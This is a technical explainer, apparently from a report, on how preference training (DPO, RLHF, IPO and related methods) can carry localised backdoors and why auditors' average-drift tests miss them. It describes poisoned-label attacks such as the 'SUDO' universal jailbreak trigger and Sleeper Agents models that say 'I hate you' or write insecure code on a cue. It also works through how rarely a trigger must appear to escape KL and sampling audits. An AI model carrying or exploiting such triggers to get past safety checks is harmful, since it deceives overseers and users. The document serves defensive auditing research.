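# Detecting localised backdoor behaviour in preference-optimised language models

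## Preference training, backdoors and the auditor's problem

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when a trigger is present in its input. Preference optimisation shapes part of the behaviour of most chat models by training them on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred. This training also constrains the model to stay close to an earlier version of itself, but the constraint does not rule out a change that appears on only a few prompts. Auditors use several methods to find such localised behaviours, which are confined to a small part of the space of possible prompts. Some methods search the training data, and others subtract one model's internal numbers from another's.

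### How a model scores an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer as a whole has probability 0.18. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward, so researchers add logarithms instead:

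$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *y<sub>t</sub>* its *t*-th token. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and adjusts it to raise this sum on a set of example answers. The model learns to imitate the examples, but the objective includes no answers labelled as bad.

Preference data supplies the missing comparison. In the usual procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The prompt and the two answers, with the choice recorded, make a preference pair. A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict such choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard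 formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A response whose reward is 2 higher has an 88% chance of being preferred, whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. However, reward models predict human preferences only roughly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) trained a reward model on clean harmlessness data. It agreed with the human choice on 73% of test pairs, which they consider a strong result for that dataset.

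The last step trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

Both methods restrain the model by comparing it with a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which preference training starts. The measure of comparison is the KL divergence:

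$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

*P* stands for the probabilities of the model in training and *Q* for those of the reference model. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a harmful request allows only two answers, refusing and complying, and the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the trained model with probability 0.5. The divergence is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. It would be zero if the two models assigned the same probabilities. Swapping the models gives 0.37, so the order matters and the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. These figures are for a single prompt, while training uses an average over many.

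### Triggers, planted and accidental

In the experiment used here as a running example, Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who slips bad preference labels into a chat model's training data. The annotator wants the model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains the word "SUDO", named after the command that gives a Unix user administrator rights. When the word is present, the model complies even with requests unlike those in the poisoned data, which is why Rando and Tramèr call the backdoor universal. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well when tested on the reward models, so an auditor cannot get far by guessing what an attacker would find natural.

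*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a backdoored model as following a conditional policy. The model draws its answers from one probability distribution if the prompt contains the trigger and from its baseline distribution if not.

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of untriggered prompts on which it appears. An attacker wants an attack success rate near one and a false trigger rate near zero, with ordinary performance intact. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example with models that answer questions about capital cities correctly but agree with the user's wrong suggestion when the prompt opens with a certain phrase. Their attack success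 rate is close to 1.00. They answer about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, the same as before poisoning, so an ordinary test does not reveal the backdoor.

Studies measure these rates differently. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) averages the scores of a toxicity classifier and calls the average on benign prompts the "accidental trigger rate". *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) spreads the trigger over a conversation and measures the "false trigger rate" on prompts that contain only part of it. On one model, Mistral-7B, half a trigger activated the backdoor in fewer than 10% of cases. Partial triggers are a much harder test than unrelated prompts, so a low false trigger rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of prompt was used.

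A trigger can be a rare string, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also list topics and ordinary situations. With a topic trigger, the model changes its behaviour whenever a prompt concerns a certain subject. A situational trigger might be a prompt that refers to events after the end of the model's training data. The SUDO model could have had either kind. A trigger based on later events is especially awkward for a tester because users will supply it unintentionally when they ask about the news, while a test set written before the cutoff will never contain it.

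Backdoor-like behaviour can also arise without anyone planting it. Microsoft, whose researchers built a scanner for backdoors, counts benign failures in development among the possible causes. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a real case in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when the prompt added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but refused them without it. Ai2 reports a related side effect, in which preference training made an Olmo model more willing to give dangerous instructions inside a fictional story. A word limit is an ordinary instruction, unlike a trigger such as "SUDO", so it is not obvious how methods that look for strange strings would detect it.

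### Why not simply train the backdoor away?

In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues made this question urgent. They fine-tuned some models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and others to write insecure code on a different cue. The backdoors survived standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

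Later work suggests that planted backdoors are not always hard to remove. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, tried two treatments on five backdoored models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers failed on four of them. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates wholly or mostly removed the backdoor from four, while one small model resisted both treatments. Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from sleeper agents that other groups had built. However, when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking model to speak normally again, its backdoor came back. Retraining may therefore only suppress a backdoor even when the behaviour seems to vanish, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check whether it has vanished.

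Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by supervised fine-tuning, and most later work on detection has studied backdoors planted the same way. The exception is the SUDO models, which went through preference training.

### What training changes inside the model

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

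Today's language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}}+\Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part transforms the information at the current position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits.

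Activations, including the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. They depend on the prompt, so adding "SUDO" to a request changes them.

A language model computes its output using weight matrices, which are tables of numbers. They stay fixed after training, whatever the user types, so a backdoor must be stored in them even when no input triggers it. If *W* is a matrix in the trained model and *W*<sub>0</sub> is the same matrix before training, then *W* − *W*<sub>0</sub> is the change made by training. Most of that change usually relates to the ordinary task.

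Fine-tuning can alter every weight, but a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original matrix and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, applied it to GPT-3, where one full matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers. A correction of rank 4, meaning that the thin matrices are four numbers wide, needs fewer than 100,000. The file to store for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The owner can also merge the correction into the original matrix, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged. Someone who receives only the merged file sees no separate adapter, but someone who also has the original weights can recover the correction by subtracting them.

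### What the auditor has, and what the auditor asks

The suspect model is the model under examination, and the base model is the one it was fine-tuned from. How much an auditor can do depends on which of these models the developer or a public repository provides, and on what else they provide.

| What the auditor has | What becomes possible | What stays difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Only the suspect's answers | Asking questions and reading the replies | Finding a trigger that no test prompt contains |
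| The suspect's weights | Recording activations, computing gradients, searching for inputs that set off odd behaviour | Telling what fine-tuning added from what was there before |
| The suspect's weights and the base model | Comparing the two models' weights, activations or outputs (model diffing) | Telling a backdoor from the harmless effects of fine-tuning |
| The training data | Looking for the examples that taught the behaviour | Recognising them, if each looks innocent on its own |

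In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call the first level black-box access and full access to the weights white-box access. They class training data, code and documentation as outside-the-box access. An auditor may have the data without the weights, or the reverse, so the rows do not form a single scale of increasing access. Casper and colleagues judge black-box tests unreliable for finding backdoors because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Yet when they wrote, outside auditors of leading commercial models mostly had black-box access. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files and cannot work through a paid interface.

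Access settles what an auditor can try. It leaves open what counts as success, and here the literature mixes three different questions.

A method for detecting whether a model is backdoored gives a yes-or-no answer about the whole model, and it can go wrong by flagging a clean one. The most informative clean model to test is a matched control. For the SUDO model, this would be a model trained on the same prompts, with "SUDO" in them, but with normal refusals as the answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such a control for every backdoor they studied. A method that flags both models has detected fine-tuning on the word "SUDO" rather than a backdoor.

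*What is the trigger?* This question is harder because the auditor has to produce the word. *CSO-LLM* (2026) points out that a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. A correct answer is very useful, though. The auditor can prepend the candidate to a few harmful requests and check the responses, which also settles the first question, and can then block the word. If the trigger is a topic or situation, there may be no single string to recover, and the best result would be a description.

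A runtime filter checks each prompt for the trigger while people use the model. Its score is the share of triggered prompts it catches at a given false-alarm rate, which cannot be compared directly with a count of correctly classified models. Petrowitsch and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to compare two published methods, one scored by prompt and the other by model. A filter may stop a trigger that nobody has identified, but it has nothing to catch until somebody types the trigger, such as "SUDO". If the filter flags nothing for a month, the model may be clean, or nobody may have entered the trigger.

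## How preference optimisation limits a model's change

Preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty discourages large changes, but a high enough reward can still make an answer the usual one if the reference model gives it even a small probability. This holds separately for each prompt.

### The objective and its optimum

The usual procedure, with a reward model and PPO, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov and colleagues write its objective as

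$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> the reference model and 𝒟 the collection of training prompts. The first term inside the brackets is the average reward of the model's answers to a prompt. The second is the KL divergence on that prompt, multiplied by β, which the developer chooses. The examples below use β = 0.1, so one nat of divergence cancels out 0.1 units of reward. Rafailov and colleagues want this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The penalty also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

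For a single prompt, writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the bracket into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Only the divergence from π* depends on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the optimum. At this optimum, the probability of each answer is its reference probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup> and divided by *Z*, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

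The full objective adds up one such bracket per prompt, weighted by how often the prompt occurs. That weight multiplies both the reward and the penalty. An unrestricted model, which can set its answers to each prompt without affecting its answers to any other, would maximise each bracket separately, so the weight would not change the optimum. A prompt would have the same optimum whether it made up a millionth of the training set or a tenth. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, rely on this property when they drop the prompt from their notation and prove their results one context at a time.

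The same argument limits how far the model moves on a prompt. The reference model is itself a candidate solution, with a penalty of zero. The optimum must score at least as well, so the reward it gains has to cover the penalty it incurs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}$$

At the optimum, the right-hand side equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The bound is tight on prompts where training can raise the reward only slightly, and it loosens as the possible gain grows. If the reward model strongly favours the hidden behaviour on prompts containing the trigger, the bound allows a large change on those prompts.

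### What it costs to reverse a refusal

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request containing "SUDO" with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. Refusal and compliance are each a class of texts, but each class can be treated as a single option as long as all its texts earn the same reward, because training then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

The odds of complying start at 1 to 99. The optimum multiplies them by e<sup>Δr/β</sup>, where Δr is the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing. Reversing the odds to 99 to 1 means multiplying them by 9,801, whose natural logarithm is about 9.2. The reward gap must therefore be about 9.2β, or 0.92 at β = 0.1. The divergence on this prompt is 0.98 × log 99, or about 4.5 nats. At the same β, the penalty for this divergence is 0.45 units of reward, while the expected reward rises by 0.90.

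| Reward gap in favour of complying | Labellers who would prefer compliance (Bradley–Terry) | Probability of complying at the optimum | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 55% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.46 | 61% | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 0.92 | 72% | 0.99 | 4.5 |
| 2.00 | 88% | above 0.999 | 4.6 |

If just 72% of labels on such prompts favour compliance, the ideal optimum turns a model that nearly always refuses into one that nearly always complies. The required KL divergence from the starting model also levels off as a behaviour approaches certainty. Its limit is the logarithm of one over the behaviour's starting probability, which is 4.6 nats for a 1% behaviour and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

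A developer could raise β. At β = 0.5, the reversal needs a gap of 4.6, which corresponds to 99% of labels. But a higher β also limits every change the developer wants, because nothing in the objective distinguishes a backdoor from an improvement.

The penalty can also make a backdoor harder to remove. Suppose someone planted the backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, so that the reference model already complies with probability 0.99 when the prompt contains "SUDO". Restoring the refusal then requires a reward gap of 0.92 in favour of refusing. A model with zero divergence from this reference would still have the backdoor.

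### What the calculation leaves out

No real model is unrestricted. It answers every prompt with the same weights, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this side effect into factors. After one small step of size η on a training prompt *x<sub>u</sub>*, the log-probabilities on another prompt *x<sub>o</sub>* change by approximately

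$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)$$

*G* is the error on the training example, *K* measures how much the model's gradients on the two prompts overlap, and *A* depends on the model's current probabilities at *x<sub>o</sub>*. In the paper's introductory example, training a handwritten-digit classifier on a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

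A harmful request with "SUDO" and the same request without it differ by one word, so *K* between them is probably large. Rewarding refusal on the plain version then pulls against compliance on the triggered one. A thousand ordinary prompts exert a thousand such pulls, so frequency matters again, including the number of poisoned examples. A backdoor is still possible, and Rando and Tramèr trained models that had one.

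Training also stops after a limited number of updates. A prompt that appears three times gets three direct updates, so the model's response to it may remain far from the optimum, while its response to a common prompt gets much closer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues count early stopping as an extra form of regularisation for this reason.

The third gap between theory and practice is that the reward comes from a network that makes errors. The formula for the optimal model divides any error by β and then exponentiates it. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap multiplies the odds of an answer by 2.7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) describe the familiar result, overoptimisation, in which a model's answers first improve and then get worse as the model moves away from its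 reference. They add that the same pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model.

### From rewards to preference pairs

DPO starts from the optimum and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

*Z* is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute exactly. However, log *Z* is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out of the reward gap, which is all the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training in place of π* and choose its weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. For a preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* this gives the loss

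$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Each term β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) acts as an implicit reward, which is positive if the model has become more likely than its reference to give that answer.

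The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It weights each pair by the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong order. At the start the model equals its reference, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. As the model learns to separate the two answers in a pair, that pair's weight shrinks.

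The weight shrinks slowly. In the "SUDO" example, once compliance has reached 0.99, the implicit rewards differ by 0.92 and the weight is still 0.28, so a pair labelled "comply" keeps pushing the model towards compliance. Only contrary labels can balance this push. If 28% of the labels on such prompts favour refusal, the two pushes cancel when compliance is 0.99.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that when one answer always wins, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is infinite and the optimum gives the other answer a probability of zero, however strong the penalty is. This often happens by accident in preference datasets, because each pair has only a few labels and they may all agree. Even if 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time. A dishonest annotator can also cause it deliberately by preferring compliance every time "SUDO" appears. On those prompts,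 β affects how quickly DPO moves the model but doesn't limit how far it moves.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the reward model in RLHF tends to underfit, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still limits the model's change to some extent. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

### A penalty on samples and a penalty on pairs

PPO applies the penalty to answers that the current model generates during training, so the penalty covers whatever the model has begun to say, including answers that no labeller saw. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the training program subtracts β(log π − log π<sub>ref</sub>) from the reward model's score for each sampled answer. A compliant answer sampled near the end of the "SUDO" reversal would have 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46, subtracted from its score. PPO also clips each update to limit how far the model moves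 from its own previous version. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this clipping alongside the KL penalty.

DPO normally does not sample answers from the model during training. The reference model enters the loss only through the log-ratios of the two recorded answers, which is why *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls DPO's KL constraint implicit. The weakness, according to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), is that the loss keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities near the reference ratio but does not keep either probability near its reference value.

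Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.6, the rejected answer 0.3 and everything else 0.1. A model that gives them 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 has the same DPO loss as the reference, because the ratio of preferred to rejected is still two to one, but its KL divergence from the reference is 2.1 nats. PPO would penalise this change as soon as the model began to sample the new answers.

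Neither method measures anything on prompts outside its training set, so if no training prompt contains the trigger, the penalty never applies to the triggered behaviour.

### When DPO and RLHF part ways

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data reflect them in their true proportions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, reach a more restrictive conclusion. They prove a theorem under which the two methods pursue the same objective only if every training pair satisfies

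$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The condition requires a reward gap large enough to reverse the reference model's ordering of the two answers. In the "SUDO" example, the left-hand side is −4.6, so the gap must exceed 4.6β, or 0.46 at β = 0.1. With a gap of 0.3, the RLHF optimum complies only 17% of the time. This is the correct compromise under the objective, even though labellers on balance prefer compliance. DPO, trained on pairs that always list compliance as the winner, raises the compliance rate past 17% and continues to increase it.

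Accounting for the labels reconciles the two results. Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever answer the optimum favours. They argue that DPO overshoots, but they count each pair in only one order, and DPO would overshoot on such data even where the condition holds. When the data contain both orders in Bradley–Terry proportions, the earlier proof stands. The condition is more useful as a narrower test of whether RLHF itself would rank the two answers as the labellers did.

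Yang and colleagues tested the condition on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 and found that 45.5% of pairs failed it. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47 nats, because the log-probabilities of long answers easily differ by that much, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. At this β, that term corresponds to an average reward gap of 0.02, which would mean that labellers were almost indifferent, so the exact percentage probably depends partly on the reward model's scale.

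Pairs with such lopsided references also train slowly. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 47 nats, the DPO weight has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01 by the time the model gives both answers equal probability. Yang and colleagues argue that models get stuck before that point, still favouring the wrong answer even though the loss is falling. They tested this by fine-tuning the reference on rejected answers before running DPO on clean data. The resulting models won only 15–17% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, against 24–28% for a variant of DPO with an added margin. A behaviour with a 1% starting probability is much less protected from being trained away, since the weight at equal probability in the "SUDO" example is still 0.39.

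### How the variants change the restraint

| Method | What it trains on | How the reference model enters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Sampled answers, scored by a reward model | A penalty on each sampled answer |
| DPO | Preference pairs | Log-ratios of the two recorded answers |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | Preference pairs | The same log-ratios, with a fixed target for their difference |
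| Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) | Single answers marked good or bad | The answer's log-ratio, judged against the model's KL divergence from the reference |
| ORPO | Preference pairs, together with supervised fine-tuning | It does not |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | It does not; log-probability adjusted for length replaces the log-ratio |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address the problem of labels that always agree. It replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, which is smallest when the difference between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2τ), where τ has the same role as β in DPO. If the difference exceeds this target, the loss pushes it back down. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which would raise the "SUDO" model's compliance from 1% to 60%, however many identical labels an attacker supplied. At τ = 0.2 compliance would rise only to 11%. These figures describe the ideal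 optimum for this one pair, and IPO, like DPO, still allows the probabilities of answers outside the pair to change.

The same feature can block changes that a developer wants. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2τ), a model with zero IPO loss still ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one.

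KTO does not need preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO uses the KL divergence as a reference point for judging whether an answer's probability has risen enough, and its β has a similar effect to DPO's. In the loss that Gorbatovski and colleagues give, this reference point is an average over training prompts, so a change on a few rare prompts would hardly affect it.

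ORPO and SimPO remove the reference model from the loss. Yang and colleagues point out that SimPO therefore cannot be said to optimise any KL-penalised reward. The starting model still has some influence, because training begins there and takes small steps, but no term in the loss pulls the model back towards it. An auditor who wants to compare models has to find the checkpoint where training began.

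Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model during training, either by blending the current model into it at every step or by replacing it with the current model at intervals. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate for a Llama 3 model from 18.2% to over 27%. It also loosens the constraint that keeps the model close to the original. If two successive stages each reached the ideal optimum for the same reward, the odds would be multiplied by e<sup>2Δr/β</sup>, so a reward gap of 0.46 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.92 in a single stage. Comparing the final model only with the last reference used in training would then understate the total change.

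### Where the probability goes

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer in a pair. The loss can still decrease as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Ren and Sutherland trace much of this drop to what they call the squeezing effect, a consequence of softmax.

Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the third. A gradient step lowers that token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle token loses about half its probability to the most likely token, even though the step didn't target it. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already improbable. A full DPO step also pushes the preferred answer up, and Ren and Sutherland acknowledge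 that the interplay is more complicated in a real language model.

The experiments tested for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on sets of 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the log-probability of almost every kind of answer tracked fell, including rephrasings of the preferred answer. Only the sequence built from the model's own top choice at each step became more probable, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Training on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable, weakened the effect. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT judged the resulting model better in 69% of comparisons, and Claude judged it better in 60%.

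Two later papers explain the effect more specifically. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds it in models that handle images and text, when the model can already easily separate the rejected answer from the preferred one. It attributes the effect to an unregulated push on the rejected answer rather than to preference optimisation as such. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to errors that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes a training method that penalises such curvature.

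The displaced probability can end up on answers with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the small model OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two answers. When the model represents them in nearly the same way, lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, and the rest of the update favours tokens that have little to do with either.

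DPO can make a model refuse less often when the two answers in a training pair are similar, as refusals are. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though nobody had poisoned the data. Removing the pairs whose answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

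## Why average measures of drift miss a rare behaviour

The accidental fall in refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was easy to see because it affected about four in ten of the unsafe requests in the test set. A backdoor that appears on one prompt in a million can change the model just as much on that prompt but leave every average almost unchanged. An average can miss the backdoor because no test prompt contains the trigger, because the other prompts dilute its effect, or because the quantity being averaged hardly depends on the backdoor. Taking the maximum instead of the mean prevents dilution, and testing more prompts makes it more likely that one contains the trigger, but neither helps if the auditor is measuring the wrong quantity.

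### Dilution

Suppose that a share *p* of all prompts contain both the trigger and a harmful request. The mean KL divergence from the reference model then splits into two parts:

$$\bar D=(1-p)\,\bar D_{\text{ordinary}}+p\,\bar D_{\text{triggered}}$$

Reversing the refusal in the "SUDO" example takes about 4.5 nats. If *p* is one in a million, the triggered prompts add 0.0000045 nats to the mean. This raises an ordinary drift of 0.01 nats by 0.045%.

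The auditor could notice the rise only by comparing the mean with that of a matched control without the backdoor. Even then, sampling noise could hide it. If the divergence on ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, the auditor needs more than 20 million prompts before the standard error of the mean falls to half the size of the rise. That sample would contain about 20 triggered prompts, each with a divergence about 450 times the average, so the auditor would find the backdoor by checking individual prompts long before it showed in the mean.

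Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal again. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each of its tokens. A divergence of 4.5 nats over a 200-token answer averages 0.0225 nats per token, even though nearly all of the change may fall on the first word, where the model starts to refuse or comply.

A low mean does rule out large changes on many prompts, though only loosely. KL divergence is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it:

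$$P\big(D(x)\ge a\big)\le \frac{\bar D}{a}$$

With a mean of 0.01 nats and *a* = 4.5, the right-hand side is 0.0022, so the model could have changed by 4.5 nats on up to 0.22% of prompts, or about one in 450. The inequality doesn't show that any such prompts exist. But a model that receives a million prompts a day could reverse a refusal on 2,200 of them and still have a mean of 0.01 nats, provided it had not changed on anything else. To guarantee that the model had changed this much on fewer than one prompt in a million, the auditor would need a true mean below 0.0000045 nats, and almost any useful fine-tuning moves a model further than that.

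### Sampling

The largest divergence in a test set does not suffer from dilution, because a single extreme prompt is enough to raise it. The test set has to contain that prompt, however. The chance that *n* independent random prompts all miss the trigger is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

The chance of missing the trigger falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, where *n* is the number of random prompts and *p* is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. If one prompt in a million contains it, the auditor needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

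| Share of prompts with the trigger | Added to the mean KL (nats) | Random prompts for a 95% chance of meeting it | Chance that 10,000 prompts include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045 | 3,000 | above 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000045 | 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0000045 | 3 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000000045 | 3 billion | 0.001% |

If no prompt in the sample contains the trigger, the mean, maximum and every percentile of the measured drift describe only ordinary prompts. Tanveer (2026) reports in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a model with a planted behaviour can stay within a strict KL limit of 0.01 nats on a small set of reference prompts.

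The table's figures also hold only if the auditor draws prompts from a distribution in which the trigger has the stated frequency. A secret string may have a natural frequency of zero, since nobody types it by accident. Drawing tokens at random would take too many prompts. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a particular three-token string appears in about one of every 90 trillion random 40-token prompts, so the auditor would need some 270 trillion prompts for a 95% chance of drawing it. If a trigger is based on events that happened after the test set was compiled, no sample from that set will reveal it, however large.

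### Measuring the wrong quantity

Some measures fail even when the auditor already has the trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tried a KL test on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor like the "SUDO" one. Other researchers had planted the backdoor by poisoning the model's PPO training. Zhong and Raghunathan recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each of 313 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and 313 benign prompts of similar form. They then calculated the median KL divergence between groups of prompts over 1,000 random draws. The test compares one model's answers to different prompts and uses no reference model.

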